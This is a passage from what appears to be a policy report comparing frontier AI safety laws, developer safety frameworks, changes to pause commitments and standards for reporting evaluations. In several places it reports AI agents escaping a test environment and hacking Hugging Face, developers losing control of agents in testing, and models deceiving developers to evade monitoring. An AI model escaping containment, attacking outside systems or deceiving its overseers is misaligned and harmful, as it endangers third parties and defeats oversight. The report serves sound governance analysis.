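### What goes only to the state

SB 53 requires a public report only when a developer deploys a model, which means making it available to a third party. Sharing it with an outside company mainly for development or testing does not count. For models used internally, a large frontier developer must send summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments to the Office of Emergency Services, the state agency that coordinates disaster response. These are due every three months or on another reasonable schedule that the developer sets.

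All frontier developers must also tell the office about critical safety incidents within 15 days of discovering them. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. Four kinds of event qualify:

- someone gains unauthorised access to model weights, or changes or steals them, and this results in death or injury
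- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour

The incident reports and the summaries on internal use are exempt from California's Public Records Act, so a journalist cannot obtain them with a records request. From January 2027, the office must send the legislature and governor an annual report on the incidents, with the information anonymised and combined.

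These definitions did not cover the best-known incident of the law's first year, in which OpenAI's agents escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face in July 2026. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The first and third definitions require death or injury, and none was reported. The fourth comes closer to covering the attack, but lawyers could argue over whether the agents had deceived OpenAI and how much they had raised the risk of a catastrophe.

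OpenAI disclosed the attack publicly anyway. In August it asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

### Penalties and checks

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it fails to publish a required document, makes a forbidden statement, fails to report an incident or breaks its own framework. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. For a company with just over $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum for one violation is 0.2% of a year's revenue, and for the largest developers it is a far smaller share. The penalty clause does not mention smaller frontier developers, although they must also publish a basic report and disclose incidents.

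The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that the state has no systematic way to find violations. It predicts that enforcement will depend on media reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. SB 53 makes whistleblowing easier by protecting employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and requiring large developers to give them a way to report concerns internally and anonymously. But it gives the Office of Emergency Services no power to inspect a developer's records or test its models.

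### The Midas Project's allegation against OpenAI

In September 2026 the Midas Project, a non-profit that monitors AI companies, alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times that year. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini and Nolan, 2026) describes the claim and OpenAI's reply.

In May, OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework to meet the law's requirement for a safety framework. The company committed to assessing each new model for four kinds of risk: cyber offence, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk, it would assign the model to one of three tiers, with different safeguards for each tier. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of the three system cards gave a tier for any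 of the four risks.

OpenAI said it was "confident" in its compliance. It had assessed GPT-5.6 and Astra under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. OpenAI said the newer document explains how those practices align with regulatory requirements.

This is a reasonable answer on cyber offence, since readers learned from Astra's "Critical" rating, the highest in the Preparedness Framework, how serious OpenAI considered the danger. It is weaker on loss of control, because the framework has no assessment of that risk, according to the Midas Project. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control.

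The legal question depends partly on whether OpenAI privately assigned the tiers. If it didn't, it may have failed to follow its framework. If it did, it may have left required summaries out of its transparency reports. If a court counts one violation per release, OpenAI could owe at most $3 million.

The Midas Project had made a similar complaint in February 2026, alleging that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards against misaligned behaviour that the Preparedness Framework required for models with "High" cyber capability. OpenAI replied that those safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work autonomously over long periods. Both disputes are about how to interpret a policy that OpenAI wrote itself. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Forlini and Nolan that companies are free to choose their rules but must then follow them. But this means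 a company can reduce its legal risk by promising less. For example, the September complaint would have had little basis if OpenAI had never mentioned tiers.

### What the state has done

California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the attack on Hugging Face, alleging that the company had knowingly developed and tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The caption of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. Those older laws also offer stronger remedies than SB 53 does. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from them, according to Associated Press' *California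 Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The complaint also shows how little a regulator may know. Bonta served OpenAI with a subpoena in September (California Department of Justice, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He now alleges that the company responded with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. He also says that OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If none of those incidents caused death or injury, SB 53 may not have required OpenAI to report any.

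No court has yet tested these allegations. An OpenAI spokesman told the Associated Press that the lawsuit singles out the company for a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI had published detailed technical and independent reports on the attack and would keep working with Bonta's office.

### What the first year of SB 53 showed

One purpose of SB 53 was to give policymakers better evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes the dilemma behind the law. Regulating too early may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. SB 53 relies on companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies are supposed to verify the companies' claims.

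In the year after the law passed, models found and exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. Ziosi and colleagues expect such incidents to become more frequent and more serious. They say California still has to decide, among other things, which companies to cover, how detailed safety frameworks should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. They also want the state to build its capacity to evaluate models and to ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. The Hugging Face attack is a good reason to ensure the latter, since it fell outside the reporting rule.

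Their account of SB 53 is more favourable than ARI's, which found no systematic verification in the law. The statute's text better supports ARI's view. The state can receive reports and sue over violations, but the "verify" half of the approach depends largely on capacity that California has yet to build. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom ordered agencies to speed up work on two newly signed laws that should help, one on independent verification organisations and one creating a register of AI auditors.

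Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since moved to organisations with a stake in disclosure rules. One member of the writing group now works at Anthropic and another at California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group now works at OpenAI. The report discloses these moves.

### The European Union: a fuller report, mostly for officials

The EU's AI Act covers many more models than SB 53. Any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must keep technical documentation and, on request, give it to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models. It must also give information about the model to businesses that build products on it. Developers of some open-source models are exempt from these duties. The act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses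 "systemic risk". The developer of such a model must also assess and reduce that risk.

The main document every such company must publish is a summary of the content it used for training, which must follow the Commission's template. California's SB 53 has no comparable requirement.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025, explains how to meet the act's other requirements. Signing is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign still has to show in some other way that it complies with the act. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

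The code's transparency chapter contains a documentation form covering the model's architecture and size, its intended uses and licence, how the developer trained it, where the training data came from, and how much computing power and energy the training took. FMTI companies scored zero on many of these topics. A company can complete the form and still score zero, because the code only encourages signatories to consider publishing it. The AI Office receives the form on request, and businesses using the model receive a shorter selection from it.

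Developers of models with systemic risk must also write a safety framework and a "Safety and Security Model Report". The report goes to the AI Office by the time the model reaches the market, with a short extension in some cases. It explains:

- how the model works and how the developer intends it to behave
- why the developer considers the remaining risk acceptable, and what would change that conclusion
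- how it identified, tested and reduced each risk
- what outside evaluators found

The developer must include random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, which makes it harder to show officials only flattering examples. The code also names four risks that every signatory must assess, the same four that OpenAI listed in its Frontier Governance Framework.

The public gets much less. Signatories must publish summaries of their framework and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive material. The concern is that publication could expose trade secrets or help attackers. Officials have a legal duty to protect confidential information, so a developer can show them details that it would cut from a public document. As a result, outside researchers can't check the tests for mistakes or judge whether the AI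 Office noticed them.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the market. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025.

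### New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 has inspired similar laws in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi and colleagues. All three states combine transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report for the American Enterprise Institute, John Bailey considers this combination the right starting point because AI changes faster than detailed rules can.

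New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, gives developers 72 hours to report incidents, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee large developers, and penalties rise to $3 million for repeat violations. Illinois's SB 315 goes further on verification by requiring annual audits from 2028. This addresses ARI's main objection to SB 53, although the audits' value will depend on what auditors may see and how much of their findings the public can read.

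| Law | Status in December 2026 | Must be public | Goes to a regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Safety framework; transparency report with each new frontier model | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | In force; Commission enforcement since August 2026 | Summary of training content; summaries of safety documents where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk | Technical documentation on request; full safety framework and model report; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
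| New York, RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Disclosures similar to California's, including a safety framework | Incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Enacted; annual audits from 2028 | Disclosures similar to California's, including a safety framework | Incident reports |

A company that operates in all these places could write one safety framework for all of them, but it may need more than one incident procedure. Under the EU code, a serious cybersecurity breach can require a report within five days even if nobody is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face fits that description much better than it fits California's definitions. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that governments increasingly agree on the outline of frontier AI rules but still disagree on definitions and scope, and that such details have often held up legislation.

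### Proposals that are not yet law

H.R. 9925, a bill in the US House of Representatives, would create federal rules, but it imposes no duties unless it becomes law. If that doesn't happen before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, the bill will lapse and supporters would then have to introduce it again. A bipartisan group of state attorneys general has urged Congress to regulate large AI models. President Trump has favoured voluntary commitments, including an accord that AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026.

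A federal law could replace state requirements or add to them. SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it, and it already allows the Office of Emergency Services to accept compliance with a federal incident-reporting rule that is at least as strict. In 2025 Trump signed an executive order aimed at blocking state AI safety laws, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, however, and SB 53 remains in force. ARI worries that Congress might adopt SB 53 as the national standard without strengthening its weak verification.

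California's own government now wants to go beyond it. On 18 November 2026 Newsom presented recommendations from state agencies and a panel of four outside experts. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* lists several that would change what developers disclose:

- They would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours, and more kinds of incident would count.
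- They would disclose how much computing power they use to automate AI development.
- Large developers would have to demonstrate that they can shut down their models in an emergency.
- Whistleblower protections would extend to contractors and former employees.

The state would also set baseline safety standards, whereas SB 53 lets each company write its own. This would answer the objection that a developer can avoid trouble by promising little. Licensed verification organisations would test models against the standards and give regulators their unredacted findings, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. Officials would learn much more than they do now, though the public might not gain as much.

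The state could also cap the use of AI to design more powerful AI and order the immediate shutdown of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic threat, as Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes. All of this needs legislation. California's legislators could propose bills from 7 December, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly after he takes office in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). Until a bill passes, California developers have 15 days to report most critical incidents and can set their own risk thresholds.

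## Disclosing a safety policy

California's SB 53 requires large developers to follow their own safety frameworks, but outsiders can check compliance only if the framework is specific. Nobody can show that a company broke a promise to "apply appropriate safeguards to dangerous models", because the company decides afterwards which models are dangerous and which safeguards are appropriate.

### What a checkable framework states

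An outsider needs to know eight things:

- which risks the framework covers
- the threshold for each risk
- which test decides whether a model has reached the threshold, and how hard testers must try to draw out the model's abilities
- what the developer will do if the model reaches it, and by when
- who makes the decision
- who can overrule that decision
- how the rules apply to models that the company uses only internally
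- how the company may change the framework

A threshold is of little use unless the policy also specifies how to test for it. If a company promises extra protections for models that give "significant" help with weapons, it can run a weak test, find no significant help and release the model without breaking its promise. A deadline for adding the protections also matters, because the company could otherwise add them months after release.

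Many frameworks focus on release, but a model can cause harm before then. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside testing "was only completed after some period of broad internal use". A framework that applies only at release would not cover that internal use.

### A worked example

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, has a threshold for known types of chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage. A model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such weapons and use them.

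| Element | What Anthropic states | Can an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | Known types of chemical and biological weapon | Yes |
| Threshold | The model can "significantly help" people with basic training | Partly: Anthropic does not define "significantly" |
| Test | No fixed test | No |
| Action | Keep or improve its "ASL-3" protections, including filters at least as robust as its first Constitutional Classifiers, which screen prompts and answers | Mostly, though Anthropic may change the details |
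| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy | Yes |
| Who can overrule them | The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve if the case for going ahead depends heavily on how risky rival models are; otherwise they learn of the decision afterwards | Partly |
| Internal use | Regular risk reports must cover some unreleased models, but only because of misalignment or automated research | Not for this risk |
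| Changes | The board approves them after consulting the trust; Anthropic publishes the new version by the date it takes effect | Yes |

The trust is a separate body that appoints some of Anthropic's directors.

Most of the elements are present, but the missing test makes the threshold hard to check. A more precise version could read as follows, with numbers that are only illustrative:

> A model reaches this threshold if science graduates who use it without safeguards complete a set of harmless stand-in tasks at least twice as often as graduates who have only internet search. An outside body approves the tasks before the trial starts. Anthropic publishes each group's size and results. Anthropic treats the model as having reached the threshold if the trial cannot rule out a doubling, or if it releases the model without running a trial.

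The last sentence matters because trials like this often give unclear results, and without a rule for handling them, the developer could pick the reading it preferred. Suppose each group has 100 people, and 10 succeed with internet search and 20 with the model. The success rate has doubled, but the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 0 to 20 percentage points, so the model might make almost no difference or might triple the success rate.

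The rule also gives developers a reason to run large trials. If 10 people succeeded in each group, the interval would run from about −8 to +8 points, which barely excludes the 10-point rise needed for a doubling. A model could therefore pass a trial of this size only if it gave almost no help.

Trials with human participants are slow and expensive, and results on harmless tasks may be a poor guide to real weapons work. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run such a trial on the flagship model the institute assessed. A developer could choose a cheaper test, as long as it commits to the test and the passing score before it sees the results.

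The vague wording has little effect on Anthropic's current models, because the company already treats Claude Opus 5.5 as capable of providing this kind of help. Vague wording matters more for thresholds that a developer says its model has not reached.

Anthropic calls its safety policy voluntary and handles the definitions in laws such as SB 53 in separate compliance documents. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, the policy advocate Nathan Calvin complained in October 2026 that Anthropic's compliance framework was weaker and had no binding provisions on internal use. OpenAI also has two frameworks, which led to the dispute over its risk tiers. A developer with more than one framework should state which it considers legally binding and which applies if they conflict.

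### Oversight bodies and whistleblowers

A framework should name the people or body with the power to stop a release, because a committee that can only give advice offers much less protection. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found weaknesses at several companies:

- OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group.
- Google DeepMind does not make clear which internal body could halt a release against the wishes of its executives.
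- Meta's framework gives the board no power over decisions to deploy a model.
- xAI names no decision-maker and no advisory, audit or oversight body.

OpenAI's arrangement at least lets readers see who has the final say. It would be more informative if the company also disclosed each time its leaders override the group, and their reasons.

Outsiders may not know whether an oversight team still exists. According to *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026), the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team remains. OpenAI could help settle such questions by publishing who is responsible for each step of its framework and updating the list when it reorganises.

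Employees are often the only people who can see that a company has broken its policy. Of the nine companies in the Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index, only Anthropic and OpenAI had published a whistleblower policy. Google DeepMind and Meta had given the institute some details or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. Even the best policies said little about how the company would investigate a report or check that its whistleblowing system worked.

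A company with a good policy can still treat people badly. The reviewers gave Meta's policy reasonable marks for quality, but criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which restricts what a person may say about the company.

Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its framework anonymously and choose who receives the report. If the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board receives a quarterly update. If Anthropic confirms a breach that creates a material safety risk, it must tell the board, but it only "may" tell the public. A stronger policy would require the company to publish the number of reports it received and confirmed each year, and a summary of each serious breach.

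### How reviewers graded the frameworks

Reviewers for the July 2026 AI Safety Index graded safety frameworks on how companies identify risks, set thresholds, reduce risks and govern the process. The grades below come from the Future of Life Institute's summary, and the reasons come from its full report.

| Company | Grade | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B− | The most detailed framework, with definitions, risk tiers and outside review, but a weaker commitment to pause |
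| OpenAI | C+ | Leaders can override the safety group, and requirements may change with competitors' behaviour |
| Google DeepMind | C | Sound security levels, but unclear authority and no audit |
| Meta | C− | Strong analysis of how harm could occur, but inadequate on chemical and biological risks |
| xAI | D | Some useful thresholds, but nothing on governance |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | No framework, but a dedicated safety team |
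| Z.ai | D− | No framework, but a dedicated safety team |
| DeepSeek | F | No framework |
| Mistral | F | No framework |

The grades reflect more than the published frameworks. Alibaba and Z.ai received grades only one step below xAI's, although neither had published a framework. Reviewers also gave companies without frameworks some credit for signing general safety commitments, which one reviewer dismissed as "generic".

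Mistral objects that the index penalises open models. It told Axios that businesses using its models can build the safety controls that suit them (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*). This is a fair reason to judge its product safeguards differently, but a weak one for having no framework. Testing before release matters even more for open models, because a developer can't recall the weights once people have downloaded them.

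### How companies changed their promises to pause

The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, set capability levels and the protections each level required. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before reaching the next level. Version 2.0, in October 2024, kept the commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, regardless of what competitors did.

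Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, abandoned that approach. Anthropic's current commitments depend on its competitors:

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| It has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
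| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs |
| A competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at similar cost | To make a significant effort to match it, though not necessarily to delay |

In other cases, Anthropic says only that it would "strongly consider" a pause. It could therefore go ahead if several companies were close together and one had weak protections, a situation the old promise would have covered.

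The definition of "highly capable" narrows the commitments further, because it covers only models that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. If a model helped people make biological weapons but had not crossed that threshold, it would require the protections in the worked example, but the first two promises to delay would not apply.

Anthropic argues that the total risk to society depends on every developer. If a careful company stops while others continue, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company may lose the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation had not yet arisen. The employee who led the rewrite defended it in *responsible scaling policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, saying that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work. The employee also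 accepted that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had committed to pausing whatever others did.

The Future of Life Institute's reviewers found that other companies had also loosened their safety policies. OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework allows it to adjust requirements in response to competitors. Google DeepMind had effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and Meta had weakened its own. Some of the four companies justified the changes by pointing to competitors.

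One reviewer wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Another concern was that conditional promises encourage a race to the bottom. If four companies each promise to delay only when the others do, all four can keep their promises without delaying.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, went further in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's grades, saying that companies were now planning to release systems "even if it's demonstrably unsafe to do so". This is too strong a description of Anthropic's policy, which still requires protections and a written explanation of why the benefits justify the risks. But the policy allows Anthropic to proceed when the risk from the whole industry is high, partly on the grounds that its own models add relatively little to it. The board and the trust must approve the decision if that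 argument plays a major role.

Anthropic's argument reasonably describes what one company can achieve alone, but it is a less convincing reason to weaken a promise before the problem has arisen. The new commitments also require much more disclosure to work, because Anthropic must compare its protections with its competitors', and outsiders need the same evidence to check whether it should have delayed. A company that makes its promises conditional on what its rivals do should publish at least a summary of its assessment of them. Anthropic's policy requires a competitor analysis in its risk reports only when Anthropic finds that the industry's risk is high and relies on the comparison to justify going ahead.

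On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026). HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* instead describes a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, to the first stage of training a new model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic might extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress.

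The decision suggests that a company can drop a binding promise and still be willing to slow down. But outsiders cannot tell whether Anthropic resumes too early unless it publishes its conditions for resuming.

### What a change notice should contain

Companies have good reasons to revise their frameworks as they learn more about the risks. But a company could also lower a standard just as a model is about to fail it, and describe the change as an update. SB 53 requires companies to justify material changes, but a company can do that without saying which commitments it has weakened or dropped.

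Anthropic's notice for version 3.0 of its safety policy omits the most important change, the end of the unconditional promise to pause. The notice, on Anthropic's updates page, calls the version a "comprehensive rewrite" and mentions the new safety roadmaps and risk reports. Anthropic did not hide the change, since the page links to a longer explanation and the policy's introduction discusses it openly, but someone who relied on the notice would miss it. The page offers marked-up comparisons for several small revisions but not for version 3.0.

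The notice for version 3.4 is better. It lists five changes, including one that reduces scrutiny inside the company. Anthropic now has to share unredacted risk reports with at least 200 employees instead of all staff with regular clearance. The notice explains that some information is too sensitive to share so widely as the company grows.

Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* is another useful model. It keeps the original wording of former goals, along with their target dates and outcomes. For example, Anthropic set a goal in February 2026 for its internal red-teaming to match or outperform its public bug bounty by January 2027. According to the page, Anthropic met the goal in October and removed it from the roadmap 13 days later. Readers can judge whether Anthropic met the goal because they can still see its original wording.

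A notice of a change to a safety framework should contain:

- the old and new wording of each commitment, side by side, including any that the company has deleted
- a statement of whether each change strengthens, weakens or only clarifies the commitment
- the reason for it, with any evidence
- who proposed and approved it, and whether any oversight body objected
- which models in development or awaiting release it affects, and whether any of them would have failed the old standard
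- the date it takes effect, with a link to the old version

A developer that revises its safety policy should name the models affected, as OpenAI's experience in 2026 shows. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, after Astra came close to the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that Astra had met the threshold. Anyone checking Astra's release against the framework needs to know which version applied and whether the rewrite changed the safeguards Astra required.

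### Are qualitative thresholds good enough?

The Future of Life Institute wants companies to replace qualitative thresholds with measurable ones. Anthropic replies that it can't yet say in advance which tests will show that a model has become dangerous. When it dropped its fixed tests in 2024, it argued that they might miss new risks or trigger precautions too early, and that its most accurate tests changed often.

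Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research shows how hard it is to choose a number. A model reaches the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, which Anthropic defines as within a factor of five. It also reaches the threshold if the rate of AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly responsible for much of the increase.

Readers of version 3.0 pointed out that "double" could mean twice as much progress or twice as much work from each researcher. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each improve threefold in a normal year, they combine to a 9-fold improvement (3 × 3). Doubling the rate would fit two years of progress into one, so the improvement would be 81-fold (9 × 9), not 18-fold (2 × 9).

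Another problem had come up by July. AI tools might greatly speed up research while other sources of progress slow down, leaving the overall rate of progress unchanged. Anthropic decided that this would not count as doubling, because the trend might continue as before. The choice is defensible, but it means a company could rely heavily on AI to do its research without meeting this part of the definition. The choice also affects the promises to delay, since only models that cross this threshold are "highly capable".

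Numbers in a safety policy still make failures easier to catch. In 2024 Anthropic reported that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It also found that some tests lacked basic elicitation techniques, and that it had not designed the tests in one area to provide the sixfold safety margin in its policy. The delay hardly mattered, but the weak elicitation was more serious. Anthropic could identify the missed deadline and margin because its policy set numbers for both. It then extended the deadline to six months and dropped the fixed margin.

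Qualitative thresholds can also be much more precise than "significantly help". Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons is about whether a well-resourced team could use a model in place of a world-leading specialist. The policy's example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhD graduates, and the policy says there might be hundreds of such specialists. It also specifies weapons whose effects could be at least as bad as COVID-19's. Even without a test score, an outside expert could use these details to challenge Anthropic's conclusion about whether a model meets the threshold.

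A qualitative threshold can still affect what a developer does. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity covers a model that can find unknown flaws and develop ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without step-by-step human guidance. The paper does not specify how many systems count as "many", but OpenAI still concluded that Astra had crossed the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

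A qualitative threshold is therefore defensible while measurement is immature, provided the developer decides how to test for it before seeing the results. A developer can keep the threshold in its framework and publish a separate test plan for each model before testing begins. The plan would state which tests will be run, how much effort testers must put into eliciting the model's capabilities, which results would count as reaching the threshold, and what happens if the results are unclear. If publishing the details would help attackers, the developer could give the full plan to an outside reviewer and publish a summary. Because each model has its own plan, the developer could improve its tests for the next model without changing the standard for the current one.

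Anthropic has already done something similar. In February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold for automated research then in force, but admitted that ruling this out required more subjective judgement than it would like. It had already promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so it published one for Opus 4.6 without waiting for proof that the model had crossed the threshold.

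## Reporting the results of safety evaluations

A developer can follow its test plan exactly and still publish results that readers will misinterpret. The system card for OpenAI's o3 model, released in April 2025, reported a score of 59% on the Virology Capabilities Test, in which models troubleshoot laboratory protocols. The older o1 had the same score, so o3 appeared to be no better at virology. But OpenAI had used a version of the test in which the model picks a single correct answer to each question. SecureBio, the organisation behind the test, later ran both models on its recommended version, in which they had to pick every correct answer, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%.

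*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) suggests that both models may have reached the limit of what the easier version could measure. OpenAI could not have followed SecureBio's recommendation, because it came out after the card. The card stated the format and lacked only an explanation of how the format might affect the comparison.

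### What a reader needs to know

Ten pieces of information help a reader to interpret a result:

| Item | What the developer should report | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The capability and the threat that the test concerns, with an example question | Readers mistake textbook knowledge for practical skill |
| Model version | The exact version, and which safeguards were on | The released model may be more capable than the one in the test |
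| Elicitation and tools | Prompts, tools, extra training, and limits on time and computing power | A half-hearted test makes a capable model look harmless |
| Tasks and attempts | How many tasks there were, how the developer chose them, and how many attempts the model had | Readers can't tell a reliable skill from a lucky run |
| Scoring rule | What counts as success, who or what grades the answers, and how refusals and cheating count | Two testers get different scores from the same answers |
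| Human baseline | How people did on the same test, who they were and how long they had | A score of 60% could be far above or far below an expert's |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval for each score | Readers mistake luck for a trend |
| Overlap with training data | How much of the test the model saw in training | The score may reflect memory, not skill |
| Recognition of the test | How often the model showed signs of knowing that it was in a test | The model may behave differently in real use |
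| Link to the conclusion | What the developer concluded, and which results would have changed its mind | The developer can reach the same conclusion whatever the results |

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025), in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, proposed a reporting standard that covers eight of the ten. It has no criterion on overlap with training data or on whether the model recognised the test. The researchers consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies.

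The current version has 28 criteria: three on the purpose of a test, nine on how its designers built and scored it, three on elicitation, three on the model's performance, five on baselines and five on interpretation. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum on a criterion and a full point for giving more detail. No single test has to meet all 28, because some criteria apply only to certain kinds of test, such as those with human graders or those with automated ones.

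STREAM covers chemistry and biology benchmarks (fixed sets of questions or tasks), although much of it would suit tests in other fields, such as cybersecurity. It does not cover red-teaming or trials with human participants. The information must be in the report itself, so that readers don't have to assemble the evidence from several documents. For example, a system card doesn't earn the points for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper.

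Like the FMTI, STREAM assesses disclosure rather than the quality of the tests. But a thorough description of a bad test at least lets an expert see what is wrong with it.

### The model and the effort behind the score

Companies often test a model while they are still training it, so the version in a published test may be weaker than the one they release. STREAM requires a report to identify the version tested and, if it differs from the released model, to estimate the difference in capability.

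Safeguards complicate the comparison further. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the safeguards on a released model can hide its capabilities. An attacker who gets round them would have a more capable model than the test suggested. But testing only a version without safeguards can also mislead, because the extra training that stops a model from refusing may make it worse at the task. In two of the chemical and biological tests in OpenAI's system card for o1, the version with safeguards scored higher. McCaslin and colleagues therefore recommend testing both versions.

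At a minimum, STREAM requires a report to describe the prompts, the tools, how testers sampled answers, and any scaffolding (software that helps a model plan and carry out a task). For full credit, the report must also give the limits on time and text, the settings that control how much the model's answers vary, and how the testers designed their prompts. In the standard's invented example, the same model scores 47.3% under ordinary conditions, 52.6% with better scaffolding, and 63.7% with more resources and the best of five attempts. A reader who saw only the lowest figure would underestimate what a determined user could achieve.

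The best of five attempts is not comparable with an average, because a model that succeeds 30% of the time will succeed at least once in five independent attempts 83% of the time. A card should give both, since the average describes ordinary use and the best attempt is more relevant if one dangerous answer could do serious harm.

### Scoring rules can change the result

Whether a model passes a safety evaluation can depend on which reasonable prompt the evaluator chooses. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, tested a small language model for stereotypes about Christian men, Christian women, Muslim men and Muslim women. They used four kinds of writing task and treated a rate of stereotyped words above 5% as a warning sign. The rate exceeded 5% for every group when the model continued a story, but for none of them when it wrote a human resources memo.

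This was a fairness test on one model, but safety tests depend on similar choices, such as how to count refusals. Suppose a model refuses 30 of 100 questions and answers 50 of the other 70 correctly. Its score is 50% if the developer counts refusals as wrong and 71% if the developer leaves them out.

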